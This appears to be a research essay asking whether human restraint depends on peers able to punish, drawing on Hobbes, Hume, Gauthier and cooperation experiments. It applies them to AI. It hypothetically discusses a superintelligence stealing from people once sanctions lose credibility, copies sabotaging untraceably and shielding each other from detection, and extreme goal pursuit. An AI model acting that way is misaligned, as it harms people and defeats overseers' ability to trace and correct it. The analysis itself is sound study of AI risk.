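# Restraint among near-equals: how far human moderation depends on peers who can punish, and whether AI would face the same check

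## The argument from human moderation and the objection from peers

AI alignment is the degree to which an AI system's goals match what people want from it. Developers do not write a modern system's goals as rules. They train it on examples and feedback, and whatever it ends up pursuing is an approximation of what they had in mind. Researchers have long worried about a very capable system that pursues such an approximation as hard as it can. Yudkowsky (2016) describes one form of this worry in *Edge instantiation*, a term for satisfying a goal in an extreme way that its author did not intend, because the extreme scores highest.

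The usual example comes from Bill Hibbard, an early writer on how to give machines good values. He suggested training an AI on pictures of smiling people and giving it the goal of making humans smile, in the hope that it would make them happy. Yudkowsky answered that a powerful enough system would fill all the space it could reach with tiny molecular smiley faces. If the system controls an amount of matter M and each face uses an amount m, it can make M/m faces, so it makes the most when m is as small as its notion of a face allows. The goal left the size of the faces open. Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general observation that maximising some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extreme values.

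Hibbard disputed the example in a reply that Yudkowsky quotes in *Magical Categories*, arguing that the system would recognise human expressions more accurately than people do and would not mistake molecular pictures for smiles. Yudkowsky answered that telling two images apart is easy, but that it is hard to get the system to count the right new images as smiles when all it has is its training examples. The example is therefore a disputed thought experiment, but the pull towards extremes is more general, and a modest target does not obviously remove it. Yudkowsky also considers a machine whose goal is worth 1 if a cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. The machine gains nothing from a fifth bucket as such, but it can raise its chance of success, and so its expected score, from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron in case something goes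 wrong.

A person who wants others to be happy might cook for her friends and visit her aunt. She learned what happiness is from examples, and her notion of it is vague enough that she would struggle to say whether a pleasant delusion counts. Yet it never occurs to her to drug the water supply to make people happy. We would expect her to be dangerous if an imprecise goal were enough to produce extremes.

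The argument from human moderation is that an AI with learned, imprecise values may stay moderate, because human values are also learned and imprecise, and the humans who hold them mostly stay moderate. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) argues that if people also learn their values largely from examples, then the differences between people arise in much the same way as the gap between a trained AI and its trainers, and might be of similar size. People live with their differences from one another all the time. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, notes that humans do not perfectly share each other's values, and resist being killed or brainwashed, but are not at present trying to kill everyone. Even Byrnes (2025), who expects future AI to be ruthless, grants in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* that pessimists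 need to explain what stops people from being ruthless.

### The objection in five steps

One possible account is that other people stop them. This is the objection from peers:

1. Human conduct is mostly moderate. People rarely pursue what they value to destructive extremes.
2. Peer enforcement explains a large part of that moderation. Peer enforcement means the costs that others of roughly similar power impose on someone who harms them or breaks a norm, by retaliation, exclusion or joint action.
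3. Peer enforcement works only under certain conditions.
4. An AI far more capable than people, or one running as many identical copies, may not meet those conditions.
5. So human moderation is weaker evidence that such an AI would be moderate than it first appears.

The example of the woman who cooks for her friends is therefore weaker evidence about how a powerful AI would behave than we might have hoped, but it does not follow that such an AI would go to extremes.

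How much peer enforcement weakens the argument depends on how surprising moderate humans would be if learned, imprecise values did *not* produce moderation by themselves. To use invented numbers, the probability of observing moderate humans might be 0.95 if such values produce moderation unaided, and 0.1 if they do not and nothing else holds people back. The observation then favours the hopeful hypothesis by 9.5 to 1. With strong peer enforcement, people with dangerous values would mostly behave anyway, so the 0.1 might rise to 0.7. The ratio would then drop to about 1.4 to 1, although no assumption about AI has changed. The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 2, and on whether "a large part" means a fifth of human moderation or nearly all of it.

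Related ideas are common. Mohseni (2026) uses bargaining theory to derive a formal argument related to the objection in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. *Alignment is social* says the basic alignment problem of human societies is getting self-interested people to act well towards others. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe that AI agents lack the norms and institutions that make it tolerably safe to delegate work to people. The last two statements fit premise 2, but neither comes with an estimate of how badly people would behave if the norms and institutions went away.

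Byrnes doesn't think checks and balances are the main reason for human moderation. If everyone were purely self-interested and only checks and balances kept order, a homeowner who installed a burglar alarm would need a reason to trust the installer. The company's good reputation might be one, but then the homeowner would need a reason to trust whoever vouched for it. The same problem arises with the people who count votes, collect taxes and guard weapons. Byrnes concludes that good-enough institutions work because something like 99% of people follow and enforce norms for their own sake, out of a built-in concern for approval, and the remaining 1% are few enough for the rest to handle.

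The 99% figure is a round guess, and the evidence for it is thin, consisting of an unscrupulous former boss who prospered and the poor record of attempts to give good constitutions to low-trust societies. But the regress is a problem for a crude version of premise 2. Punishing people is a burden, and a purely selfish person would often leave it to somebody else. If Byrnes is right, peer enforcement cannot fully explain human moderation, because it depends on motives that it does not supply at the moment of enforcement. This does little to rescue the argument from human moderation, though, because Byrnes expects future AI to lack those motives unless developers find a way to build them in. The inference from humans to AI is therefore still weak, but for a different reason.

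### Moderate conduct and moderate values

Premise 1 is about conduct, but the hopeful inference needs a premise about values. Conduct is what someone does in their actual circumstances, while values, in the sense that matters here, show in what they would do in other circumstances, including ones where they could do anything they liked. A person can behave moderately for years while holding values that would have terrible results if that person had more power.

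Grace makes this point about people while arguing against the case for AI catastrophe. She claims that an AI's values need not match human values exactly. The range of ordinary human values sits within a larger range that incentives in the environment can keep in line, and society relies on this a good deal. Particularly evil people mostly do nothing too objectionable, because behaving worse is not in their interests. So an AI could have fairly bad values and still behave tolerably. But she concedes that the larger range is "probably smaller for more capable creatures such as advanced AIs", though still of some size.

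That concession is surprising in a list of counterarguments, because it grants part of premise 2 and gives some support to premise 4. Grace also does not estimate how fast the range shrinks as capability grows, and the objection is much more serious if the range shrinks to almost nothing than if it halves.

Her other remarks support the gentler answer. She says that taking over the universe would in principle help with most of her many goals, including romance, but she never considers it because it would take extraordinary resources and effort. She accepts that it would probably be easier for an AI, but reasonably asks whether it would be so much easier that a laughable plan would become the obvious one. Still, much of the difficulty for a human comes from other people, who would notice, refuse to help and fight back, so her explanation partly depends on peers.

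Grace also applies the standard argument for AI risk to corporations, which pursue goals, outdo individuals and do not share human values exactly, yet which people keep more or less under control. The differences from AI seem to me too obvious for this case to count for much. Corporations are made of humans, as Grace notes, and they operate among other corporations, courts and governments that can hurt them. They are a good example of restraint by incentives, but they provide little evidence about restraint where those incentives are missing.

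The same gap between conduct and values appears in a model of AI. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) considers a superintelligence that gives zero weight to human welfare and can either trade with people or steal from them. People cannot take away its power to steal, but they can impose sanctions through government. A sanction is any loss that others impose on a party because of what it did, from a fine or lost trade to expulsion, shutdown or death. Let H be the harm that theft does to people and C the harm they suffer by imposing the sanction. If C is greater than H, punishing hurts them more than letting the theft pass, so the threat is not credible. If C is less than H, they have reason to carry out the threat, which can be enough to make the AI trade.

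While the threat holds, an observer who watched only the trades could not distinguish this AI from one that cared about people, because it acts moderately even though its values contain no moderation. The result also assumes that the AI's power is limited enough that human governments can still hurt it.

### Where restraint comes from

A sports club's treasurer who has sole access to its bank account may leave the money alone for different reasons. She may expect an audit, followed by disgrace and a criminal charge, which is restraint from sanctions expected now. She may think stealing is beneath her and refuse to do it even if she knew no one would ever check. This is internalised restraint, which a person or system shows even when it expects no sanction. Or she may be fond of the members and not want them to lose their summer trip, which is direct concern for others.

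A treasurer who leaves a club's money alone may fear the audit, care about the members, or think stealing is beneath her. Her behavior looks the same in each case, so telling the motives apart requires changing her circumstances. If the audit is cancelled, a treasurer who feared only the audit starts to steal. If a treasurer manages the account of a club whose members she dislikes, concern for them no longer protects it, though her sense that stealing is beneath her still might. Most real treasurers presumably have some of each motive, which makes it hard to say how much of human moderation any one of them explains. The shares need not even add up to a whole, because where either of two motives would have been enough, removing only one changes nothing.

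This distinction determines where to look for AI safety. Carlsmith places much of the hope in something like internalised restraint. He accepts that if an AI had long-term goals that were not exactly right and optimised for them extremely hard, the resulting world would be roughly worthless by human standards. He was more reserved in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), where he said that talk of edge instantiation makes this conclusion feel natural but does not provide an airtight argument for it. But he thinks developers should mostly avoid giving AI such goals and should instead build an AI that follows instructions and rejects options for going rogue. Those motives apply to the AI's actions, so they can tolerate a good deal of error in its other values. The treasurer who would not steal, however much good she could do with the money, is a human example. If she would still refuse to steal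 after all auditing ended, an AI with the same kind of restraint would not need peers to keep it in check.

Peer enforcement can be a present incentive, like the audit, or a past cause of character. Perhaps the treasurer's parents punished her for stealing when she was six, and other children shunned her for cheating, and she now has a conscience that works without them. Perhaps, much further back, people disposed to play fair left more descendants because their groups punished cheats. In either case, she would stay honest for at least a while if enforcement were removed today, so an experiment that removed it for an afternoon would show very little about how she came to be honest.

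If past enforcement made humans moderate, a powerful AI could be moderate without facing any peers, provided that training gave it the right character. The objection then depends on whether training does so. Soares doubts it in *niceness is unnatural*, arguing that human kindness depended on detailed features of our ancestors' environment and minds, and that there were many other ways to get the benefits of kindness without being kind. A defender of the hopeful view can answer that copying a result does not require repeating its history, since engineers built aeroplanes without repeating the evolution of birds. Carlsmith also points out that today's systems start from an enormous body of human writing and acquire concepts like honesty early in their training. Knowing what honesty is does not make a system honest, but it gives training a starting point that was missing when humans evolved.

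### Four conditions for peer enforcement

Human moderation depends most clearly on circumstances when people hold back because they currently expect sanctions. Four circumstances matter most, and each can vary in degree.

- The others can hurt you. There is rough equality when no party is so strong that the others, alone or together, cannot hurt it or withhold what it needs. The strongest person alive has to sleep, and three weaker people can usually overpower him. David Hume already saw in the eighteenth century that creatures too weak to make their resentment felt could not count on justice from people. An AI far more capable than humanity might stand in that relation to everyone.
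- You will meet again. Most sanctions arrive later, as a refused loan or a broken alliance, and they deter only someone who will still need the loan or the ally. An AI that could secure everything it wanted in a single move would have little to fear from the next meeting.
- Your acts can be traced to you. Victims and bystanders have to know whom to punish. A capable AI might hide what it did. Copies raise a further problem, where a copy is another running instance of the same trained model: people may know that one of ten thousand instances sabotaged a system and be unable to tell which, and switching off the guilty one may cost the others nothing they care about.
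- The enforcers' interests differ from yours. A shopkeeper's neighbours help to catch a thief partly because they get no share of the takings and could be robbed next. If copies of one model all want the same outcome, a copy on guard duty has no such reason to report another that is pursuing it. A variant, meaning a modified model with possibly different goals, might have one.

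## Rough equality as a condition of justice

In 416 BC Athens and its allies landed more than three thousand soldiers on Melos, a small island that wanted to stay out of the war between Athens and Sparta. The historian Thucydides presents the talks that followed as a dialogue, in which the Athenian envoys refuse to discuss whether the attack is just. They tell the Melians that questions of right come up only between equals in power, and that otherwise the strong take what they can and the weak have to put up with it.

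The Melians tried to deter Athens by warning that an empire that showed no mercy could expect none if it fell, and that attacking one neutral would turn the others into enemies. The Athenian envoys said they would accept those risks. They thought sparing Melos was more dangerous, because their own subjects would see it as weakness. They did offer to let Melos keep its land if it paid tribute. Melos refused, and after a siege the Athenians killed the men and sold the women and children into slavery.

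Thucydides composed the speeches, at least in large part, so the dialogue is better evidence of how a Greek observer understood power than of what anyone said on the island. It also conflates a normative claim, that the strong owe the weak nothing, with a predictive one, that the strong will not hold back. A reader who thinks the massacre was unjust can still agree with the envoys that any other city as powerful would have done the same.

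The objection from peers needs only the predictive claim. Human moderation would depend heavily on peers if powerful people routinely mistreated the weak, and much less if they were reliably kind, whether or not they had a duty to the weak. Most later philosophers who wrote about equality of power were at least partly interested in the normative claim, so the predictive parts of their arguments have to be separated from the normative ones before they can be applied to AI.

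### A bargain among the vulnerable

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates' companion Glaucon presents the theory that justice is a bargain, though he says he does not believe it himself. According to this theory, doing wrong is good for the wrongdoer, but the harm of suffering wrong outweighs the benefit of doing it. People who cannot do wrong without also suffering it therefore agree not to wrong one another, but anyone strong enough to do wrong safely would be mad to join the agreement. Justice is thus a compromise between what people would like best, which is to wrong others with impunity, and what they fear most, which is to be wronged and unable to take revenge.

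Glaucon supports this with a story about a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. If a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, Glaucon says, they would act alike. The ring hides the shepherd without making him any stronger. Others can no longer trace his acts to him, so their strength is of little use against him.

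Glaucon offers almost no evidence for this prediction beyond the claim that everyone privately believes injustice pays. Socrates eventually concludes that the soul ought to do justice with or without the ring, which leaves open how many ring owners would act justly.

The most famous argument that people really are equals in power is in Hobbes (1651), *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind, as Concerning Their Felicity, and Misery*, a chapter of *Leviathan*. Hobbes argues that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others who face the same danger. People in foraging societies have sometimes joined together to kill a would-be tyrant. Hobbes finds minds even more equal than bodies, because practical judgement comes from experience, and equal time gives everyone equal experience of whatever they equally apply themselves to. But he sets aside science, the skill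 of reasoning from general rules, because very few people have it. His argument for mental equality therefore leaves out an ability in which an advanced AI might far exceed us.

Hobbes thinks that rough equality by itself makes people fight. Two people of equal ability have equal hope of getting what they want, and if they want the same thing they become enemies. Each knows that the other might attack, and the most reasonable protection is to strike first and to go on subduing people until nobody left could be a danger. A common power that can punish them all stops this. Equality still matters because it means that no one can end the war by winning it, but peers who can hurt you also give you a reason to hurt them first. Premise 2 of the objection should therefore not attribute human moderation to rough equality alone. Peers also need some way to make sanctions predictable and peace safer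 than a first strike.

In Hobbes, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a "fool" asks why he should keep an agreement, even once a common power exists, if breaking it would benefit him. His best example is a man who gains so much by breaking his word that he can ignore what other people think of him and what they can do to him. Hobbes replies that nobody can hope to survive by his own strength or wit without allies. A man who openly reasons like the fool can join an alliance only if its members misjudge him, and stay in it only if they fail to notice the danger. He cannot sensibly rely on either for his survival. If he seizes a throne, he also teaches others to take it from him in the same way.

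This is a good reply to an ambitious duke, because dukes need allies and usurpers usually fail. It gives much less reason for restraint to someone who can do without allies, or who can make them by running more copies of himself. Hobbes considers the extreme case in *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, where he discusses God's right to rule. He argues that ordinary people set up governments because none of them could rule the rest by force. Had there been a man of irresistible power, there would have been no reason for him not to rule everyone as he saw fit. Hobbes means this as a claim about right, and he imagines the ruler defending his subjects as well as governing them, but they could do nothing if he decided to stop defending them.

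Hobbes also has an argument for equal terms that does not depend on physical equality. Even if nature has made people unequal, those who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms, so everyone who wants peace has to treat them as equals. Refusing to submit therefore gives the weaker party leverage, meaning the ability to withhold something another party needs or to harm it. The Melians also refused to submit, but it did not help them, because Athens could get what it wanted without their agreement.

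### Creatures too weak to resent us

A century later, Hume argued in *Of Justice* that justice exists because it is useful, and he supported this by imagining circumstances in which it would have no use. If every good were as plentiful as air, nobody would need property. After a shipwreck, people would grab whatever kept them afloat, whoever owned it. Perfectly benevolent people would not need boundaries between their fields, and a good man stranded among ruffians would have to look after himself. Hume concluded that justice is useful only when goods are moderately scarce and people are moderately selfish.

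Hume then imagines rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they cannot resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoke them. He thinks the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing against our will. Our kindness would be "the only check, by which they curb our lawless will". Nothing we did to them would ever inconvenience us, so rules of justice would be useless to us.

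The passage can be read to mean that justice requires rough equality of power. Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, points out that Hume's earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* listed moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness as conditions of justice, but not equality. She thinks he added equality because he was wondering about women. The *Treatise* had described conventions that demanded chastity of wives, and it was fair to ask whether women had any part in making them. In Hume's own account, the weak gain their rights by dividing the strong. He says that men, when united, are everywhere strong enough to keep women in slavery, but that women can usually charm some of them into breaking with the rest.

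Cruise (2020), in *The Elements of a Humean Theory of Justice*, argues that Hume requires interdependence rather than equal power. Hume tests each of his other conditions at both extremes, such as superabundance and desperate want, so the weak creatures should also be one extreme of a condition. The other extreme appears two cases later, where Hume describes beings so self-sufficient that each can survive and reproduce alone, and says they would have no justice either. Physical strength does not obviously vary between those two cases, but dependence does, since the weak creatures depend on us completely and the solitary beings depend on nobody. Cruise adds that Hume leaves animals outside justice even though many are stronger than people.

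Zagorac (2015) reports in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* that Hope also reads the equality condition as pointing to interdependence. The argument from the two extremes is persuasive, but the point about animals seems weaker, since Hume specified inferiority of mind as well as body, and people with ropes and a plan can overpower a bull. Cruise also lists holding one another accountable for breaking the rules among the capacities that justice presupposes. This restores part of the power condition, because a creature that cannot make us feel its resentment cannot hold us to account.

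Interdependence may protect a party that could never win a fight, if the strong need its cooperation. But being needed is not enough. Slave owners depended heavily on slave labour, and they used the whip and the law to stop the slaves from withholding it. The weak get some protection when they can refuse to supply what the strong need without suffering more than they can bear, and when the strong can't easily force them or find a substitute.

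### Hart on law and Gauthier on bargaining

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gives the most modest version of the idea in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He lists a few plain facts about people that explain why every lasting legal system restricts violence and protects some kind of property. One is "approximate equality". People differ in strength and intelligence, but nobody is strong or clever enough to dominate the others for long without help, since even the strongest has to sleep. This gives everyone a reason to accept a system of mutual forbearance.

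Hart treats rough equality as a contingent fact. Some people might have been vastly stronger than the rest and hardly needed sleep, and they would have had much to gain from aggression and little from compromise. He thought relations between states were a real example of such inequality, because states differ so much in strength that sanctions cannot work among them as they do among citizens.

Hart thought most people obey the law for reasons other than fear, and that sanctions mainly assure them that others will not take advantage of them. This fits Byrnes's argument that institutions depend on people who follow norms for their own sake. Rough equality also matters here, because it means a few offenders will be weaker than everyone else combined. But Hart saw that one group can use the same system of sanctions to subjugate another. A society of slave owners may have courts, contracts and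 strict rules against theft that restrain the owners in their dealings with one another but do nothing for the slaves.

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is more ambitious because Gauthier tries to derive moral constraints from rational self-interest. Equality therefore matters to him as a condition of a worthwhile bargain. He compares a straightforward maximiser, who breaks an agreement whenever doing so benefits him, with a constrained maximiser, who keeps fair agreements with people who seem disposed to keep theirs. Other people can partly tell which sort a person is.

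A simplified version of his calculation shows where power comes in. Let a player get 1 by cheating a partner who cooperates, c if both cooperate, and u if they do not cooperate at all, where u is less than c and c is less than 1. Suppose nearly everyone is a constrained maximiser. Two of them recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and a straightforward maximiser manages to pass as one of them with probability q. The constrained maximiser can then expect u + p(c − u), and the straightforward maximiser u + q(1 − u), so keeping agreements pays better when

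p/q > (1 − u)/(c − u).

If c is 2/3 and u is 1/3, the threshold on the right-hand side is 2, so constrained maximisers must recognise each other more than twice as often as a cheat fools them. If one player becomes strong enough to get 0.6 without any agreement, and everything else stays the same, that player's threshold rises to 6. The threshold grows without limit as u approaches c, and once u is larger than c, the player has no reason to cooperate even if cheats always get caught.

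Gauthier uses a fable to answer the case of a strong party that raises u by force. Masters free their slaves on condition that the slaves keep serving them voluntarily, which would save everyone the cost of whips and guards. Once free, the slaves see no reason to keep to terms they accepted only because of the whip. Gauthier concludes that rational people will comply with a bargain only if it starts from a position without coercion. The fable gives the masters a reason not to expect voluntary service on such terms, but no reason to stop using whips if whips are cheap. Gauthier accepts this. He holds that beings can expect to gain from cooperation only if their capacities are roughly equal or complementary, and that his theory gives a party that does best by coercion no reason to stop.

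The three accounts would therefore fail at different points. For Hobbes, a person stops being an equal when neither stealth nor alliances can threaten him. Hart argues that giants would make ordinary legal restraint unstable, but he draws no conclusion about what they owe anyone. In Gauthier's theory, even a giant may have reason to cooperate with people who can do something it cannot, depending on how much more it could get with a bargain than without one. Bargaining between humans and AI depends on the same comparison.

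### The complaint about the powerless

Many philosophers think these consequences count against Hume's theory. Cruise reports that Brian Barry and Martha Nussbaum object that the theory cannot explain what is wrong with oppression. One of the main purposes of justice is to protect the weak from the strong, so a theory fails if it lets justice lapse when the gap between them becomes wide enough. Nussbaum argues that Hume's criteria would exclude people with physical and mental disabilities, as well as women and animals. Allen Buchanan asks whether people who contribute nothing could then be used for research on pain or for testing bullets.

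The usual reply is that morality still protects those whom justice excludes. Cruise notes that on Hume's theory we have an obligation wherever we would disapprove of neglecting it from an impartial point of view, and we would certainly disapprove of torturing the helpless. Justice covers only the duties that arise when people maintain conventions together to solve shared problems. This answers Buchanan's examples, but it doesn't fully answer Barry and Nussbaum, who think the powerless have a claim to fair treatment. Someone could fulfill a duty to be gentle with the powerless while owning everything the powerless use.

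According to Zagorac, Barry observes that humans might meet a species with far more advanced technology and become the creatures who cannot make their resentment felt. If Hume is right, justice would not apply between that species and us. Most people will find this hard to accept, and it may well be a good reason to reject Hume's theory of justice. But even if Barry is right about what that species would owe us, it might still treat us as the Athenian envoys said the strong treat the weak.

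The normative question could still affect the prediction indirectly, since people sometimes act on what they believe they owe. A visitor that accepted Barry's view and cared about acting justly would leave us alone even if we posed no threat. That would be internalised restraint, and how often it holds against a strong temptation is an empirical question.

### Whether kindness is a reliable check

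Hume's reply to the Athenian prediction is that humanity restrains us where justice does not, so the safety of the powerless depends on how strong that humanity is. His own example suggests that it can be weak. Hume says Europeans were so superior to the "barbarous Indians" that they were tempted to think of them as such powerless creatures, and threw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". Yet the people they mistreated could and did fight back. If imagining that people were powerless was enough to suppress compassion, compassion was a poor safeguard for the powerless, whom Hume had relied on it to protect.

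Zagorac gives several reasons to expect this. People can feel Hume's humanity toward any creature that can suffer, but they mostly act on it for those close to them. Acting on it is also optional, apart from a few special duties such as a father's to his children, so someone who feels sorry for a stranger and does nothing has not broken a rule. And people act on it only after meeting their own interests, whereas the weak most need protection when their interests conflict with ours.

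Even sincere kindness may go wrong. Zagorac takes an example from Michael Ridge in which travellers with advanced technology find a people whose planet is about to become uninhabitable. The inhabitants understand the danger but refuse to leave. The travellers move them by force to another planet where they will live just as well, believing that this is for the inhabitants' good. The inhabitants have no say, because the travellers are restrained only by their own idea of what is good for the inhabitants.

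Still, the envoys' prediction is false if it means that the strong always do whatever they can. A baby cannot retaliate and has nothing to withhold that its parents need, yet most parents make great sacrifices to look after it. People are also gentle with their dogs, but they kill tens of billions of farm animals a year, many of them after lives in very poor conditions. A pig is no more able to punish us than a dog is, and not obviously less able to suffer. The difference in treatment seems to depend on which animals we are fond of and which we like to eat. A more defensible prediction is that without rough equality, the treatment of the weak depends on how much the strong happen to care about them, and that people often stop acting on that care when it requires large sacrifices.

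Even the care of children depends partly on power as well as kindness. A parent who beats a child may have to answer to relatives, neighbours and the police, who are the parent's equals although the child is not. Baier observes that children make no laws but can have rights under the laws that adults agree on. She suggests reading Hume as saying only that the powerless cannot *depend* on such protection. They get it when some of the strong care about them and can punish the others. Peer enforcement can therefore protect people who are not peers of the strong, provided there is more than one strong party and they do not all want the same thing.

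## Retaliation between parties who meet again

Hobbes's reply to the fool holds only if a man who breaks his word will need allies later. Game theorists study this deterrent with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the other gets S, where T > R > P > S.

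In a single game, defecting pays better whatever the other player does, because T is more than R and P is more than S. Two selfish players therefore end up with P each, although both would have preferred R.

Players who may meet again can do better, because each can make future cooperation depend on what the other does now. The harshest way is to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect forever, a strategy called grim. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one. It can stand for the chance that there will be a next round, for patience, or for both. Against a grim partner, cooperating forever is worth

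R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ),

while defecting brings T once and P in every later round:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Suppose a player earns 5 for defecting against a cooperator (T), 3 when both cooperate (R) and 1 when both defect (P). A defector then gains 2 today and loses 2 in every later round. The threshold probability of another round is 2/4, or 0.5, so a selfish player will cooperate if each further round is at least that likely.

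### When one side grows stronger

Suppose one player becomes stronger, perhaps by building better defences or learning to make what it used to buy from the other, and so does better than before when both are hostile. If its P rises from 1 to 2, its threshold rises to 0.67. If P reaches 2.9, the threshold is about 0.95, because hostility now leaves the player only 0.1 a round worse off, and it must expect about twenty more rounds for those losses to cancel out a gain of 2. Once P exceeds R, the stronger player, like Gauthier's player, does better without an agreement and has no reason to keep the peace, however patient it is. The weaker player may still be willing to, since its threshold is still 0.5, but it can't keep the peace alone.

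The weaker player can try to secure cooperation by giving up part of its payoff. Suppose P is 2.9 for the stronger player, and the weaker one hands over 1 of its 3 units whenever both cooperate. The stronger player's threshold drops from 0.95 to 0.48. The weaker player now gets only 2 from cooperating, so its threshold rises to 0.75, which is still easier to meet than 0.95. Athens offered Melos a similar arrangement when it asked for tribute.

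The payoffs in this example are invented, and nobody knows what the real ones would be between people and a powerful AI. But the example suggests that a growing advantage may weaken restraint slowly at first and then very quickly as P approaches R.

The calculation also helps to make the four conditions for peer enforcement more precise. How much the others can hurt you is the gap between R and P. Whether you will meet again is δ. Tracing does not appear in the formula, because each player sees what the other did. If the victim can identify the culprit only with probability q, the condition becomes

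δ/(1 − δ) ≥ (T − R)/(q(R − P)).

With the original payoffs and a one in ten chance of identification, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.91.

The remaining condition, that the enforcers' interests differ from yours, holds because each player cares only about its own payoff, so a victim who gets S has a reason to retaliate. Suppose instead that S is 0 and the players are copies of one model that care only about their combined payoff. If one exploits the other, the pair gets 5, and retaliation would cut this to 2. The copies would have little reason to exploit each other, since cooperation brings them 6, but neither would want to punish the other for exploiting an outsider, since a fight would lower their combined payoff.

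The size of the temptation, T − R, also matters, though it is not one of the four conditions. For a party that could take everything in one move, T would be very large and δ would effectively be zero.

### Whether people respond to the threshold

Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, tested the theory on 390 students who played prisoner's dilemmas for money. In half the sessions, a die roll after each round decided whether a pair would play another, and no two students met in more than one match. After three matches to learn, students cooperated about 9% of the time when there was no chance of another round, 27% when the chance was one half, and 37% when it was three quarters.

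Dal Bó tested whether people simply cooperate more in longer games. He had other students play exactly four rounds, the average length of a game with a three-quarters chance of continuing after each round. In the fourth round, 11% of the students who knew the game was ending cooperated, compared with 35% of those who might have to face the same partner again.

Dal Bó also used two sets of payoffs, with thresholds of 0.54 and 0.45, so a continuation chance of one half was slightly too low for the first and slightly more than enough for the second. Both players cooperated in 3% of rounds with the first set and 19% with the second. Such a large effect from a small change in payoffs is good evidence that something like the calculation above influences what people do.

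Yet passing the threshold did not guarantee cooperation. With a three-quarters chance of continuing, which is enough under either set of payoffs, both players cooperated in only 21% to 26% of rounds and both defected in nearly half. The theory allows this, because a selfish player who expects the other to defect forever should defect too. In later experiments, reported in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011), cooperation fell to low levels as players gained experience when it could not be an equilibrium, a pattern in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. When it could be an equilibrium, it prevailed only under conditions stricter than the threshold. The threshold is therefore a better guide to when retaliation will fail than to when it will work.

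### Groups of unequal players

Strength can also mean having more than others. Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues studied this in *Social dilemmas among unequals* (2019) with a public goods game, in which members of a group contribute to a common pot. In each round, player i receives an endowment e_i and contributes some, all or none of it. The game multiplies each contribution by the player's productivity, r_i, and divides the total equally among all n players. Since r_i is more than 1 but less than n, a contribution makes the group richer and the contributor poorer.

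They prove that full contribution by everyone can be an equilibrium only if every player i with an endowment satisfies

(δ/n) × (the sum of r_j e_j over the other players j) ≥ (1 − r_i/n) e_i.

The left side is the value to player i of the others' next contributions, weighted by δ, and the right side is what player i saves by contributing nothing now. This is the same comparison as before, δ(T − P) ≥ T − R, applied to each player separately.

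If two players both have a productivity of 1.6, the richer player's threshold is a quarter of the ratio between their endowments. It is 0.25 if they are equally rich and 0.75 if one has three times as much as the other. If one has more than four times as much, no value of δ is high enough. Hauser and colleagues show that, whatever the productivities, full cooperation is impossible once one player has too large a share of the endowment. The others then have too little to withhold, even if the rich player is still vulnerable to attack.

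Moderate inequality can help, though, if players differ in productivity. In a pair, a player with a productivity of 1.9 gets back 0.95 of every token she contributes, so she loses only 0.05. A player with a productivity of 1.3 loses 0.35, so he is more tempted to hold back. If he is given less money and she is given more, he gains less by holding back, and she can withhold more in response.

Hauser and colleagues tested these predictions on 436 people recruited online. Participants played in pairs for at least twenty rounds, and after the twentieth round and each later one there was a 50% chance of another. The thresholds in the table follow from the condition above.

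| Condition | Endowments of players 1 and 2 | Productivities of players 1 and 2 | Lowest δ that allows full contribution | Share of all tokens contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything equal | 50, 50 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.25 | 72.2% |
| Unequal endowments | 75, 25 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.75 | 49.0% |
| Unequal productivities | 50, 50 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.37 | 72.8% |
| Richer player more productive | 75, 25 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.23 | 73.5% |
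| Richer player less productive | 25, 75 | 1.9, 1.3 | None | 45.5% |

Contributions were much lower in the two conditions with the highest thresholds. Unequal endowments greatly reduced contributions between equally productive players, even though a threshold of 0.75 was within reach for most of the game. One possible reason is that grim is a poor strategy for people who make mistakes, because one mistake ends cooperation forever. In the simulations of Hauser and colleagues, cooperation depended instead on a forgiving strategy that punishes a lone defector for a single round and then resumes cooperating. This milder threat can't deter a richer player with 75 tokens, who gains 15 by defecting once and loses only 5 in the round of punishment. If both players have 50 tokens, the gain is 10 and the loss is 30. Retaliation that allows for mistakes therefore seems to need more equality than the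 grim calculation suggests.

The pairs in the last row still contributed almost half their tokens, although full contribution could not last. The richer players often gave 25 of their 75 tokens, matching the *number* their partners gave rather than the share. Retaliation can support that arrangement because the partner's 25 tokens are worth more to the richer player than the 25 she gives. A weaker party may therefore secure some restraint even when it can't secure full cooperation, but the amount shrinks with what it has to offer.

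A very capable AI would presumably be both richer and more productive than people. With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, the more productive player can be up to thirteen times as rich before full cooperation becomes impossible. This is mostly because she loses so little by contributing, and it has little to do with her partner's power. The game also rules out theft, so the poorer player can always keep at least his own endowment, a protection the Melians did not have.

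### How hard punishment has to hit

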